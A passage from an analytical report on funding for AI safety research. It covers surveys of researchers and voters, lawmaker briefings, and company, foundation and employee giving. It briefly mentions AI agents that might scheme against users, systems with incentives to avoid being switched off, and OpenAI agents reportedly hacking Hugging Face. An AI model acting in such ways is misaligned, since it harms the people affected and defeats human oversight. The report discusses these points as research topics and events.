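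The accord is voluntary. Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, the Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Burnham wants a 2027 agreement between the G20 countries to include independent verification among its principles. A private funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, has offered a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting independently supervised inspections between leading AI companies.

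### What scientific bodies add

Scientific bodies rarely have much money of their own, but they can make a subject respectable, set priorities, supply reviewers and run programmes for governments. The table compares five efforts with the funding that followed.

| Body or document | What it called for | Funding that followed |
|---|---|---|
| AAAI panel, 2008–09 | Research on predicting and verifying the behaviour of complex systems | No dedicated call for years |
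| Research priorities letter, January 2015 | Work on making AI robust and beneficial, with a detailed list of topics | Musk's grant programme, the same month |
| International AI Safety Report, January 2025 | A shared account of risks and evidence; no policy recommendations | The Alignment Project, six months later |
| Singapore Consensus, May 2025 | Research on assessing risk, building trustworthy systems and controlling them after release | The Alignment Project, under three months later |
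| CIFAR, from 2024 | Its own research programme | Canadian government money, from the start |

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) is the field's main scientific society. Its president, Eric Horvitz, convened a panel that met at Asilomar in California in February 2009. Members were sceptical that machines would suddenly become far more intelligent than people or that humans would lose control of them. They nevertheless wanted more research on how to keep complex systems from behaving unexpectedly, but their support did not lead to any funding.

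The Future of Life Institute organised both the 2015 letter and the grants that followed, and Musk was already one of its supporters. This helps explain why the letter looks so successful by comparison, with a call for proposals within days and winners who worked on many of the listed topics. The letter did not persuade an outside funder, but it gave a willing donor a list of topics to fund and gave cautious academics evidence that leading colleagues thought the subject worth their time.

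Thirty nations agreed at Bletchley to have the International AI Safety Report written, and Britain commissioned it and housed its secretariat at the AI Safety Institute, as DSIT told Parliament. About 100 experts took part, with Bengio as chair. Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) describes the report as an effort to build political as well as scientific consensus.

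In a letter about the institute's new name, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, cited the report's warning that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. The institute had provided the report's staff and could now cite the report as a reason for its own work. The experts reached their own conclusions, and the arrangement is common in public science. But the report was partly a product of the government's interest in AI safety, so it can't be the original cause of that interest.

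The link between the Singapore Consensus and later funding is weaker still. More than 100 researchers, including participants from China and the United States, met in Singapore in April 2025 and agreed on priorities the next month. The Alignment Project covers many of the same topics, but the institute must have been planning a fund of that size, with about ten partners, before the document appeared. The most likely explanation for the overlap is that the same experts informed both. The document may matter more for countries that had no research agenda of their own, and for cooperation between governments that agree on little else.

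CIFAR is the only body in the table that turns priorities directly into grants. It had supported research on neural networks, including Bengio's, when few others were interested, and it already ran Canada's national AI strategy. When the government wanted a safety programme, CIFAR already had reviewers, contacts and a record of backing unfashionable work. Using CIFAR saved time and put some distance between ministers and the choice of projects.

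Reviewers are the scarcest resource these bodies supply. A government with £27 million to award needs people who understand alignment proposals and have no stake in them, and few people meet both conditions. Bengio chaired the international report, helped to write the Singapore Consensus, advised the Alignment Project and founded one of its grantees. His expertise explains all four roles, but the report, the consensus and the advisory board share some of the same people, so they do not count as three independent endorsements. Adding reviewers from statistics, security and safety engineering would make the next endorsement more credible, even if they needed longer to learn the subject.

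## Surveys and experiments: which audiences can be persuaded

Surveys, experiments and campaigns that record every meeting give a better idea of how hard each audience is to persuade than a list of government programmes, which reflects only the officials who said yes. They also count the people who said no. However, most measure opinions, clicks or signatures rather than funding for research.

### AI researchers

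In October 2023 AI Impacts sent a survey invitation to about 20,000 people who had published at any of five leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, and 2,778 took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 70% of the 1,329 respondents who were asked the question wanted society to prioritise AI safety research more than it did.

The question broadly defined safety research as work mainly meant to reduce AI's risks rather than improve its abilities. The examples included policy research, and one version added work on bias, so a researcher could say yes while thinking of unfair hiring software. Another question summarised Stuart Russell's account of the alignment problem, in which a very capable system follows its instructions exactly even when they don't capture what people meant. Of the respondents, 54% called this a very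 important problem or among the most important in AI, and 57% thought it was harder than other problems in the field. But respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on.

A funder can't use the 70% to estimate how many researchers would give up money for their own subject, because the survey didn't ask them to make that choice.

Support has grown since 2016, when 47% wanted safety prioritised more. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) put the figure at 68%, but cautioned that the two surveys defined safety differently. Most of the recorded increase came before ChatGPT. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024. In October 2025, *FAQ* (Grace, 2025) described the results as "coming soon", but the AI Impacts blog still listed none in May 2026, so the best figures are now three years old.

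Only 15% of the researchers replied, and worried people may have been more likely to answer. Grace argues that this had little effect. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", AI Impacts offered participants $50, and about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Respondents who had barely thought about the social impact of very capable AI gave a median 5% chance of human extinction or a similar disaster, the same as everyone else. This comparison covers the risk estimate and not the 70% figure, but it makes it unlikely that a few activists produced the overall results.

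Researchers can support safety work and still dislike the usual arguments for it. In the same survey, 55% of those asked thought people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.

In early 2022, Vael Gates tested arguments about AI risk in interviews with 97 AI researchers, 92 of whom had submitted papers to two major conferences. The researchers were divided on whether highly intelligent systems would fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and on whether such systems would have an incentive to avoid being switched off. Sceptics commonly answered that developers would solve these problems in their normal work, or that testing would catch them before release. Many assumed that someone else was already working on the problem.

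Five to six months later, 51% reported that the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. That is a strong result for one conversation, but there was no comparison group, and people may give a friendly interviewer the answers they think are wanted. Of the 55 who discussed working on alignment themselves, 13 (24%) were potentially interested. Gates tended not to raise the subject with firm sceptics, so the share among all 97 would probably have been lower.

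Almost all of the 13 said they would need to learn more, or need a specific research question or an incentive. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) similarly finds that many skilled AI experts have had little exposure to safety ideas. It also notes Gates's finding that machine learning researchers prefer technical material by their peers over philosophical arguments.

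A request for proposals gives researchers both a question to work on and money to work on it. The British Alignment Project attracted more than 800 applications, so offering funding may persuade researchers at least as well as arguments do. It is harder to show that researchers' views persuade funders. Researchers control few budgets, and no funder is known to have increased its spending because of the 70% result. They do influence funding indirectly, by reviewing proposals and advising governments.

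### Wealthy donors

Donors have given large sums after being persuaded, but nobody appears to have run an experiment on these donors. The accounts of how they were persuaded come from the donors, their advisers and the organisations that received the money.

Those accounts describe a few people whose changes of mind had very large effects, such as Musk, who was persuaded before his 2015 gift, and Karnofsky, who was persuaded before Open Philanthropy made AI risk a priority. Specific research problems helped persuade Karnofsky, and Gates's interviewees also wanted specific problems.

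The public record doesn't show which rich people heard the same arguments and declined. It also omits refusals by governments, but private meetings are even less well documented.

Donor advisers report how much money they direct, but not how much of it would have been given without their advice. Longview Philanthropy directed about $60 million to AI safety in 2025, and one of Founders Pledge's funds granted just over $1 million in the first half of 2026. Some of Longview's donors must have sought it out because they already cared about AI. If its advice was responsible for a quarter of the money, the advice raised $15 million for AI safety. If most of its clients would otherwise have given elsewhere, the figure is several times higher. Longview could narrow the range by asking new clients, before advising them, how much they planned to give and to what.

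Donors also seem to influence one another. Tallinn's matching offer probably helped the first round of Lightcone Commons exceed its forecast, although some contributors were already funding AI safety and may only have changed where they gave.

Persuasion can also wear off, as Musk's change of interest and Good Ventures' withdrawal from some subjects showed, so a donor adviser has to keep donors as well as recruit them.

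### AI company staff

Hardly anyone has surveyed the staff of the leading AI companies as possible donors. The closest evidence comes from the AI Impacts survey, in which researchers in industry, like those in universities, gave a median chance of at least 5% to human extinction or a similar outcome. But these published researchers worked at many kinds of company and were not necessarily rich. The survey also did not cover the engineers, salespeople and managers who hold shares in the leading companies.

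The rest of the evidence is testimony. Some safety staff at OpenAI have resigned and criticised the company, in some cases risking shares worth millions of dollars. At Anthropic, most early employees already belonged to the AI safety community. Their concern reflects whom the company hired rather than persuasion at work, and it is little evidence of what the thousands who joined later think.

Early staff at AI companies may already believe that AI is dangerous, but a fundraiser still has to convince them that outside research is worth paying for when they can work on safety themselves, and that they should give soon instead of waiting for their shares to rise. Anthropic's donation matching also gave some of them a financial reason to donate. Comparing employees who could use the matching with those who joined too late would be a good test of its effect, but only the company has the necessary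 records.

### Policymakers

In an experiment in late 2021, Daniel and Kaylyn Schiff, working with an AI think tank, emailed more than 7,300 American state legislative offices. They randomly assigned each office to receive a story, expert information or only a description of the think tank. They also randomized whether the message dealt with technological competition or with ethics. One story concerned Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software.

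*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) found that stories raised engagement by 34% compared with the plain description, and expert information raised it by 28%. The researchers treat the two as equally effective. These increases are relative, so if 100 out of 1,000 offices had responded to the plain message, about 134 would have responded to a story. Messages about competition and ethics also worked equally well, and *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) adds that this held for both parties.

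The emails were randomly assigned, so the messages must have caused the difference. But engagement meant clicking a link or signing up for a webinar, which doesn't show that a recipient would vote for a budget.

The same team then invited the legislators to complete a survey. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, report 129 responses, a rate of about 2%. Support for regulation and support for spending came apart:

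| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Manage AI carefully | 96% agreed |
| Start regulating now rather than wait | 65% agreed, with no clear party difference |
| Require companies to assess the risks of some products | 45% would support a law |
| Fund AI research and development | Similar support in both parties |
| Increase government's capacity and expertise in AI | Republicans 31 percentage points less supportive than Democrats |

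Risk assessments came second among possible laws, after privacy, so support for research funding was presumably no higher than 45%. The question also covered AI research in general, most of which aims to make AI more capable. The gap over government expertise matters more for safety, since a public institute that tests models is a form of government expertise. An American campaign might therefore do better with Republicans by proposing grants to universities rather than a larger agency.

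These answers predate ChatGPT, and Jacobson and colleagues think the early agreement between the parties has since weakened. Legislators may be no surer of their views now. A March 2026 poll of Ohio's legislature received 40 replies, and Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) describes continuing confusion about what the rules should be and who should make them.

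ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to prevent the development of superintelligent AI, has published the best record of face-to-face persuasion. Its adviser Leticia García Martínez briefed more than 70 members of the British and devolved parliaments between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. García Martínez writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that 80% to 85% of them were only somewhat familiar with AI, and that one in three agreed to support the campaign publicly.

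She found it useless to start by asserting that AI might cause extinction, because lawmakers had no reason to believe a stranger. Instead she showed them the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement and the names of the scientists and chief executives who had signed it. Polls, press articles and comparisons with the safety rules for bridges and medicines also helped. One lawmaker trusted company boards to stop anything too dangerous, and a parliamentary aide thought ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes. Some lawmakers suspected that the chief executives were exaggerating to attract investors, and she answered that independent scientists and departing employees had given the same warning.

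According to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, ControlAI had 125 supporters by May 2026 and had held more than 160 meetings. About 48.5% of the politicians it met who did not already support the campaign signed afterwards. About three staff worked on the outreach for sixteen months, or four person-years, which comes to roughly 31 signatures per person-year. Counting the whole organisation's staff of 9 to 15 lowers the figure to between 6 and 10.

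lgonza belongs to a volunteer community that some of ControlAI's staff founded, and ControlAI commented on a draft. The assessment ranks the campaign among the fastest of nine, but the ranking depends on whom one counts. Only about half of the 93 supporters at Westminster were members of the House of Commons, a rate of roughly 35 MPs a year. Zero Hour, a climate campaign, recruited 192 MPs in five and a half years, which is also 35 a year. The People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on the European Union, recruited 87 in twelve months. ControlAI's cause was much less familiar, so equalling Zero Hour is still impressive, but it was not clearly faster.

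Signatures are also a poor guide to results. Friends of the Earth's climate campaign got 412 MPs to sign a motion, which was easy for them to do, and Parliament passed the law the campaign wanted within three and a half years. ControlAI's supporters have so far contributed to two debates in the House of Lords and proposed an amendment that would let ministers shut down AI systems in an emergency. When ControlAI passed 100 supporters, a government spokesperson told The Epoch Times that the government's position had not changed (*More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*).

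No research money can be traced to the briefings, and ControlAI wasn't asking for any. Its *Campaign Statement* calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. Britain gave its AI Security Institute another £120 million in October 2026, but the security incidents that summer are a likelier cause. Roughly half of the lawmakers willing to take a meeting will sign an alarming statement, which is more than many people expected. But since no research money can be traced to those meetings, the 48.5% signing rate is not the chance of success in the break-even formula for advocacy.

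### The public

Most Americans already worry about AI. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, one of five surveys that Our World in Data (November 2026) compares, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

Concern varies a good deal between groups. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares two earlier surveys that used the wording of the 2023 extinction statement. Among 1,001 American voters, 70% agreed that the risk should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates surveyed a year later. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 41% of voters under 35 were concerned, compared with 73% of those 65 or older. The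 institute campaigns for AI rules, but both sources show lower concern among young people.

Policy polls are mostly about rules. In the institute's June 2026 poll, 65% of voters preferred mandatory government review of the most capable models, and 22% preferred voluntary review. Balara (2026) reports a Fox News poll in which 77% called federal action on AI regulation extremely or very urgent. In the same poll, 54% thought the technology industry should have a great deal of responsibility for the issue, and 51% said the same of the federal government. So some voters who want AI made safe may expect companies to pay for it.

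There seems to be no published experiment on whether a message increases support for public spending on AI safety research. The closest experiments tested support for spending on AI itself. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues ran one within a nationally representative American survey, described in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*. People who read a description of AI as social progress supported developing and funding it more than people who read a description of it as a Pandora's box. Pictures alone, including menacing robots from films, made no difference.

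Brodeur and co-authors tested messages about AI's effect on energy use. Negative messages increased support for regulation but reduced support for government subsidies to adopt AI-enabled technology. Whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the message made little difference. This seems to conflict with García Martínez's experience, but she relied on a long list of famous names in a private meeting, which is a much stronger appeal to authority than a label on an online message.

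People who fear AI might support rules for AI but oppose any budget with "AI" in its name. Or they might see safety research as protection and want more of it, as people who fear disease support medical research. An experiment could test this by giving everyone the same warning about AI, then asking half of them about funding an "AI research programme" and half about funding a "programme to test whether AI is safe".

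### Whether alarming messages backfire

Some campaigners think talk of extinction drives people away. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children were the strongest. They suggest this is because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to care about dangers unlike anything in their own lives.

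They were studying what would move people to take part in a campaign, which is harder than raising concern. A message that comes last in such a test can still do some good. Their evidence that warnings had failed also predates the events of 2026. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face that July, so campaigners no longer have to rely on imagined examples. In *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), the consultancy Engagious tested a message that began with jobs, children and privacy, moved on to the July incident and only then mentioned threats to humanity.

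Critics also fear that warnings about extinction distract people from present harms. In three experiments with a total of 10,800 people, Hoes and Gilardi (PNAS, 2025) showed participants headlines about catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. The headlines about catastrophe increased concern about catastrophic risks without reducing concern about immediate harms. This is good evidence that such warnings don't distract individual readers, and it also counts against the idea that people simply reject frightening messages. But *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that institutions might still be distracted. A ministry with a single budget has to choose which risks to spend it on.

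The most serious version of the objection is that alarm about AI speeds up the race to build it. Someone who hears that AI will be immensely powerful may decide to build it first. Worry about large-scale risks has already helped motivate the founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Governments could react the same way. Britain's £100 million taskforce began as a plan to accelerate the country's own AI.

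The risk of alarming people probably depends on what the speaker asks for. The Schiffs found that legislators responded to ethics as readily as to competition with China, so advocates gain nothing by describing AI as a race. Offering a remedy also helps. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, support for banning local data centres was 57%, but fell to 38% when pollsters offered safety standards as an alternative. People who are alarmed but given no proposal choose their own response, and a powerful official might choose to build faster.

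### Why concern rarely turns into research money

Respondents to these surveys did not have to name a tax they would pay or a programme they would cut, and people tend to rank AI low when they have to choose between problems. In 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues drew on a survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, who ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. AI has become more prominent since, but people who are very worried about it may still vote on the price of food.

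People may also want more safety research but see no reason to pay for it because they expect others to act. Gates's researchers thought that companies or governments were dealing with the problem, one of the lawmakers trusted company boards, and many voters expect the industry to handle it.

A simpler explanation is that hardly anyone asks for the money. ControlAI asks for regulation, and the proposals in the Engagious test were government testing, incident reports, a way to switch off dangerous systems, export controls, state laws and more public control over data centres. If campaigns never ask for research budgets, the fact that they haven't won any is weak evidence that asking would fail.

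Research is cheap enough that it may not need a public campaign. The British institute's 2025/26 budget was less than £1 per person in the country, a sum ministers can approve without an election promise. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that officials and organised interests mostly decide policy on subjects that voters rank low, and they see this as a reason to make AI more prominent. The same argument gives someone who only wants a research budget a reason to start with the officials.

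### Comparing the audiences

| Audience | Best evidence | What it measures | Did research money follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | Survey of 2,778 people and 97 interviews | Opinions and some reported actions | None known; researchers mostly apply for other people's money |
| Wealthy donors | Their own accounts and those of advisers | Gifts, but not refusals | Yes, hundreds of millions of dollars a year |
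| AI company staff | Testimony, and survey answers from industry researchers | Concern about risk | Some, largely from people who already cared |
| Policymakers | Experiment on 7,300 offices and 160 briefings | Clicks and signatures | Not from these efforts |
| The public | National polls and experiments on messages | Opinions | None known |

Wealthy donors are the most important audience as a direct source of research money, although there is little good evidence on how to persuade them. In May 2026 Coefficient Giving's staff expected Good Ventures, one couple's foundation, to give about $1 billion to AI safety that year, more than ten times the annual budget of Britain's AI Security Institute. But there are few donors this wealthy, and many of the most receptive have probably given already.

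Policymakers come second. They are the only group for which there is experimental evidence that outreach works, and governments can fund research for longer than most donors. That evidence does not cover requests for money. A campaign could test such requests cheaply by asking half of the lawmakers it briefs to support a research budget and the other half to support regulation, then comparing how many in each group agree and what they do over the following year.

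Company staff could overtake both, because of how much their shares are worth, but there is too little evidence to rank them.

Researchers and the public rank lower as sources of money, and researchers are the more useful of the two. In Jacobson's survey, legislators of both parties ranked academics second among the groups they would listen to on AI's ethical and social effects. Six academics testified for a 2022 Colorado bill to restrict facial recognition, and it won Republican votes. The year before, a Colorado bill on insurance algorithms had no academic witnesses and passed on party lines. Two bills are weak evidence, especially since they differed in other ways, but they suggest that persuaded researchers may be most valuable as witnesses.

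The public matters more for regulation. Voters already favour binding rules by large margins, and legislators need some protection from industry lobbying to pass them. Donors who want the law to make companies pay for safety may therefore need public support more than any other kind of support. A national advertising campaign would do little for a donor whose goal is more interpretability research next year.

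## Company filings and pledges: money from AI firms and their staff

Anthropic sold its first public shares in November 2026 at $83 each. Figures in *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) imply that the company, its staff and its founders had pledged about $248 billion to good causes, valued at that price. That is more than 130 times what the listed philanthropic funders expected to give to AI safety in 2026, but hardly any of it has a named recipient yet.

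AI companies and the people they have made rich can pay for safety research in four ways.

| Stream | Who decides | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Research inside the company | Managers, under the company's board | OpenAI's Superalignment team |
| Company grants to outsiders | Company staff, or a body that several companies pay for | AI Safety Fund, Nvidia's donated computing |
| Foundations and funds that hold company shares | The foundation's board, or the company itself if it owns the fund | OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic Public Benefit Fund |
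| Gifts by founders and employees | Each giver | The Anthropic founders' pledge |

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI formed its Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, an alignment researcher. They planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then run it on a very large scale. This would take a lot of computing power, so OpenAI promised the team 20% of what it had secured by then, to be used over the next four years.

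The promise was smaller than it sounded because it did not grow with the company. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing in the first year and doubled its supply every year, for a total of 1,500 units over four years (100 + 200 + 400 + 800). The announcement could mean that the team would get 20 units every year (about 5% of the total) or 20 units spread over the four years (about 1.3%).

Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team and moved its members to other groups. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had lost out to "shiny products". Fortune reported the same month, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that managers had repeatedly refused its requests for processors and that it never received close to the promised 20%.

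Fortune's sources were anonymous and some may have had grievances, but Leike supported part of their account under his own name. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied to Leike that the company had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it. OpenAI does not appear to have published how much computing the team received. The four years would have run until July 2027, so the company could in theory have caught up, but the team meant to use the computing lasted only ten months.

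Outsiders had no way to enforce the promise. Researchers inside a company can put pressure on it only by leaving, as Leike did, and he joined Anthropic within weeks. His departure embarrassed OpenAI but didn't get the team the processors it had been promised.

Anthropic's safety researchers have somewhat more protection from investors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust that can elect most of the board and is designed to have no financial interest in the company. A separate company belonging to the seven founders has 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Outside shareholders would find it hard to force cuts to safety research if the founders and trustees objected. Anthropic must also balance profit against the interests of people affected by its work and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. But these rules do not set a minimum budget for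 safety research, so Anthropic's managers could still shift computing power from it to products, as OpenAI's reportedly did.

### Grants to outside researchers

The AI Safety Fund was the leading companies' main joint attempt to pay for outside research. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set it up in late 2023 with donors including Jaan Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences, and raised over $10 million. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 projects that shared more than $5 million, chosen from over 100 proposals. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received money to build monitors for AI agents that might be scheming against their users. Other grantees studied biological risks, hacking and groups of interacting agents.

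These were useful subjects, including one that companies' own researchers had neglected. But the fund was tiny for four companies of this size, and philanthropists paid for part of it. It also became less independent when the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own industry body, took over its management from the Meridian Institute, a nonprofit that announced in June 2025 that it was closing. As of 1 November 2026, the fund had announced no new grants that year. The Forum plans to spend what remains on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks.

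A company's outside grants can depend on the same few people as its internal research. In December 2023, OpenAI launched a $10 million programme of outside grants with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. The Superalignment team was behind the programme, which lost its sponsor when OpenAI disbanded the team five months later.

Companies often contribute their own products or services. Nvidia's $250 million contribution to British research on AI agents consists of computing power. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's service for adapting AI models. Mercor's $5 million fund can pay for researchers' hours and for the time of experts from Mercor's own platform.

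Such gifts cost the company less than their stated value. If Nvidia spent 30 cents to supply each dollar's worth of computing, the $250 million gift would cost it $75 million. The value to researchers depends on what they would otherwise have bought and whether they have staff to use the gift. If a group that had planned to spend $20,000 on Tinker receives $50,000 in credits, it saves the $20,000 and can run $30,000 worth of extra experiments. It would gain almost nothing if nobody were free to run experiments.

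The conditions on these grants also tend to suit the funder. Thinking Machines supports research on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and it had recently released two of its own. Its suggested topics include safeguards that survive later tampering and ways to tell whether a dangerous ability is missing from a model or merely hidden, both of which matter well beyond the company. Mercor accepts applications only from the United States and Britain, and excludes startups that, like Mercor, sell AI training data.

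OpenAI's newest research grant is small but has better terms. EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (2026) reports that the researchers will control their own conclusions and publish negative or inconclusive results. Two months earlier, The Straits Times reported $1 billion in tools and help for cyberdefence, 500 times as much.

### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation has far more money than any of these grant schemes, because it owns a large stake in OpenAI. Its three programmes are life sciences, AI resilience, and support for civil society. The AI resilience programme covers the safety of AI models, AI's effects on young people, and protection against biological threats and cyberattacks.

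The table shows the foundation's progress by late September 2026 towards its goal of investing at least $1 billion in a year, using Inside Philanthropy figures from the *AI safety funder bulletin*.

| Stage | Sum |
|---|---|
| Announced in seven commitments | $815 million |
| Approved in grant agreements | Over $750 million |
| Paid to recipients | Nearly $200 million |

Recipients had therefore received about a quarter of the announced sum, which is normal for multi-year grants. But the foundation counts approved agreements towards its $1 billion goal, so it could reach the goal long before recipients have the money.

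The published grants have mostly gone to causes other than AI safety research. Mahajan and Trefethen (2026), in *Public Data for Health*, announce more than $125 million for scientific datasets, including data on how the body absorbs drugs. They argue that some valuable datasets never get made because no single institution gains enough from paying for them, which is also the main economic argument for funding safety research. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) names 163 American nonprofits that will share $50 million. The foundation is also working with the Rockefeller Foundation on a $50 million programme that uses AI to improve city services.

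In June, the foundation was finalising $130 million of resilience grants. If it split them equally between the programme's four subjects, model safety would get about $33 million. That would still make the foundation one of the larger funders of technical safety research, though well behind Coefficient Giving.

The foundation had still not published a list of these grants by 1 November, possibly because it was short of staff. Its resilience team has three named members: Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, who leads it; Divya Siddarth; and Dan Wattendorf, who handles biological threats. The foundation was advertising for a programme officer for model safety. Michael Belinsky, an experienced grantmaker, left Schmidt Sciences, where he ran the AI safety programme, and joined the foundation in July. Researchers cannot apply for money, so for now they depend on the foundation's staff finding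 them.

### The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund

In October 2026 Anthropic committed 846.8 million shares, then about 5% of the company, to a new Public Benefit Fund. The shares were worth $74 billion at the 23 November closing price of $87.64.

The fund is a limited liability company wholly owned by Anthropic. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that this structure allows switching between different forms of giving. The structure also exempts the fund from some rules that apply to charities. American private foundations generally have to distribute about 5% of their assets each year, or around $3.7 billion for a foundation of this size. Anthropic has not announced a timetable for distributions or said who will choose the recipients. It has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations.

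There are reasons to doubt that much of the money will go to safety research. Anthropic says it keeps safety and interpretability research inside the company because the work has commercial as well as public value. Its main example of a possible use for the fund is helping workers whose jobs are affected by AI. It also mentions large gifts to traditional nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups of people.

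But the same reasoning could support outside safety grants. If commercially valuable research belongs in the company, the fund should pay for research that has public value but no commercial value. That would include work companies tend to neglect, such as studying failures that arise between different developers' AI agents. Anthropic has not drawn this conclusion, so researchers who want the money will have to argue for it.

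Anthropic's other recent commitments also suggest that its outside giving won't necessarily go to safety research. They include $200 million for work on AI and jobs, $150 million for a fellowship that places early-career workers in nonprofits, and $50 million for charities around San Francisco. Anthropic also gave $40 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. This donation could lead to stricter rules, but it doesn't pay for research.

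### What the founders and employees have promised

Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares. The Associated Press valued the pledges at $112 billion, based on the listing price, which implies that the founders together owned about $140 billion of shares, an average of $20 billion each.

In its share prospectus, Anthropic calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders could lawfully keep everything, and they have not settled on amounts, dates or recipients. Founders often hold on to shares to keep control of their company, but Anthropic's founders can give away their ordinary shares without losing control, because their 50.1% of the votes comes from a single special share with no economic value.

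Anthropic's founders have broad charitable interests. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) describes two of them, Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan, discussing which charities do the most good when they were still doctoral students. People who choose charities this way may well fund AI safety, but they may also decide that malaria nets do more good per dollar. According to the US Treasury secretary, at least one founder will soon donate to a government savings scheme for children.

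Anthropic employees' pledges are smaller but firmer, because the company matches them. It adds three shares for every share pledged by longer-serving employees and one for every share pledged by newer ones. About half the staff take part.

Suppose a long-serving employee gives 10,000 shares at $87.64:

- The employee's gift is worth $876,400.
- Anthropic adds 30,000 shares, worth $2,629,200.
- Charity receives 40,000 shares, worth $3,505,600.

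The long-serving employee gives up 25 cents for each dollar that charity receives, before any tax deduction. A newer employee who gave the same number of shares would raise $1,752,800 in total. A tenth of the long-serving employee's total would provide about $350,000 for AI safety research, more than twice what the research group Timaeus started with.

TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion in stock, valued at $95 a share, and that the company would add about $53 billion, an average match of 2.3 to 1. If the company matches every gift at either 3 to 1 or 1 to 1, about 65% of the pledged stock must get the higher rate (0.65 × 3 + 0.35 × 1 = 2.3). Most of the money therefore comes from longer-serving staff, who are also more likely to come from the AI safety community.

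Anthropic pays the match in new shares, so other shareholders bear the cost by owning a smaller portion of the company. Weinberg reports in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the figures Anthropic gave prospective investors included a non-cash expense for its charitable giving.

### When the shares can move

A lockup bars insiders from selling their shares for a period after a listing, which stops a rush of sales from depressing the price. For most Anthropic staff it lasts up to 180 days from 18 November 2026, so it should end by mid-May 2027, or when the company publishes its first-quarter results if that is earlier. Until then, many employees also can't give away most of their shares.

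The founders' lockup lasts up to 365 days, until November 2027, though they may be able to release some shares after about 180 days. A research group should therefore not count on this money to pay salaries in January 2027.

Even after the lockup, many gifts will go first to donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity from which the donor later recommends grants. The donor gets a tax deduction when the shares go in, but the law sets no deadline for paying the money out. An employee could make a $3.5 million gift in 2027 that reaches no researcher until the 2030s.

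Adam Nash, who runs Daffy, a provider of donor-advised funds, expects AI workers to give faster than earlier generations of rich people, though he has a commercial interest in attracting them as customers. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, also expects more urgency from donors who think AI could be either wonderful or disastrous, but he says few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

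### How much might reach safety research

Companies have published sums of about $270 million for outside safety research:

- $250 million in computing from Nvidia
- Over $10 million for the AI Safety Fund, including its philanthropic backers' share
- £5.6 million (about $7.5 million) from OpenAI for the British Alignment Project
- $5 million from Mercor

Only about $20 million of this is cash or close to it. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon have also supported the Alignment Project, but their individual contributions are not public. The OpenAI Foundation's planned grants for model safety will add more. None of the $248 billion promised in Anthropic shares is publicly reserved for safety research, although some employees have surely decided to fund it.

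Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving projects that wealth from AI will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy across all causes, according to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. This would increase total American giving by about 6%. In May, Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, had calculated a figure of at least $37 billion. Both estimates are based on the value of the leading AI companies, so both would be too high if investors have overvalued those companies. Less than 5% of Berger's $40 billion would match everything the listed philanthropists expected to give to safety research in 2026.

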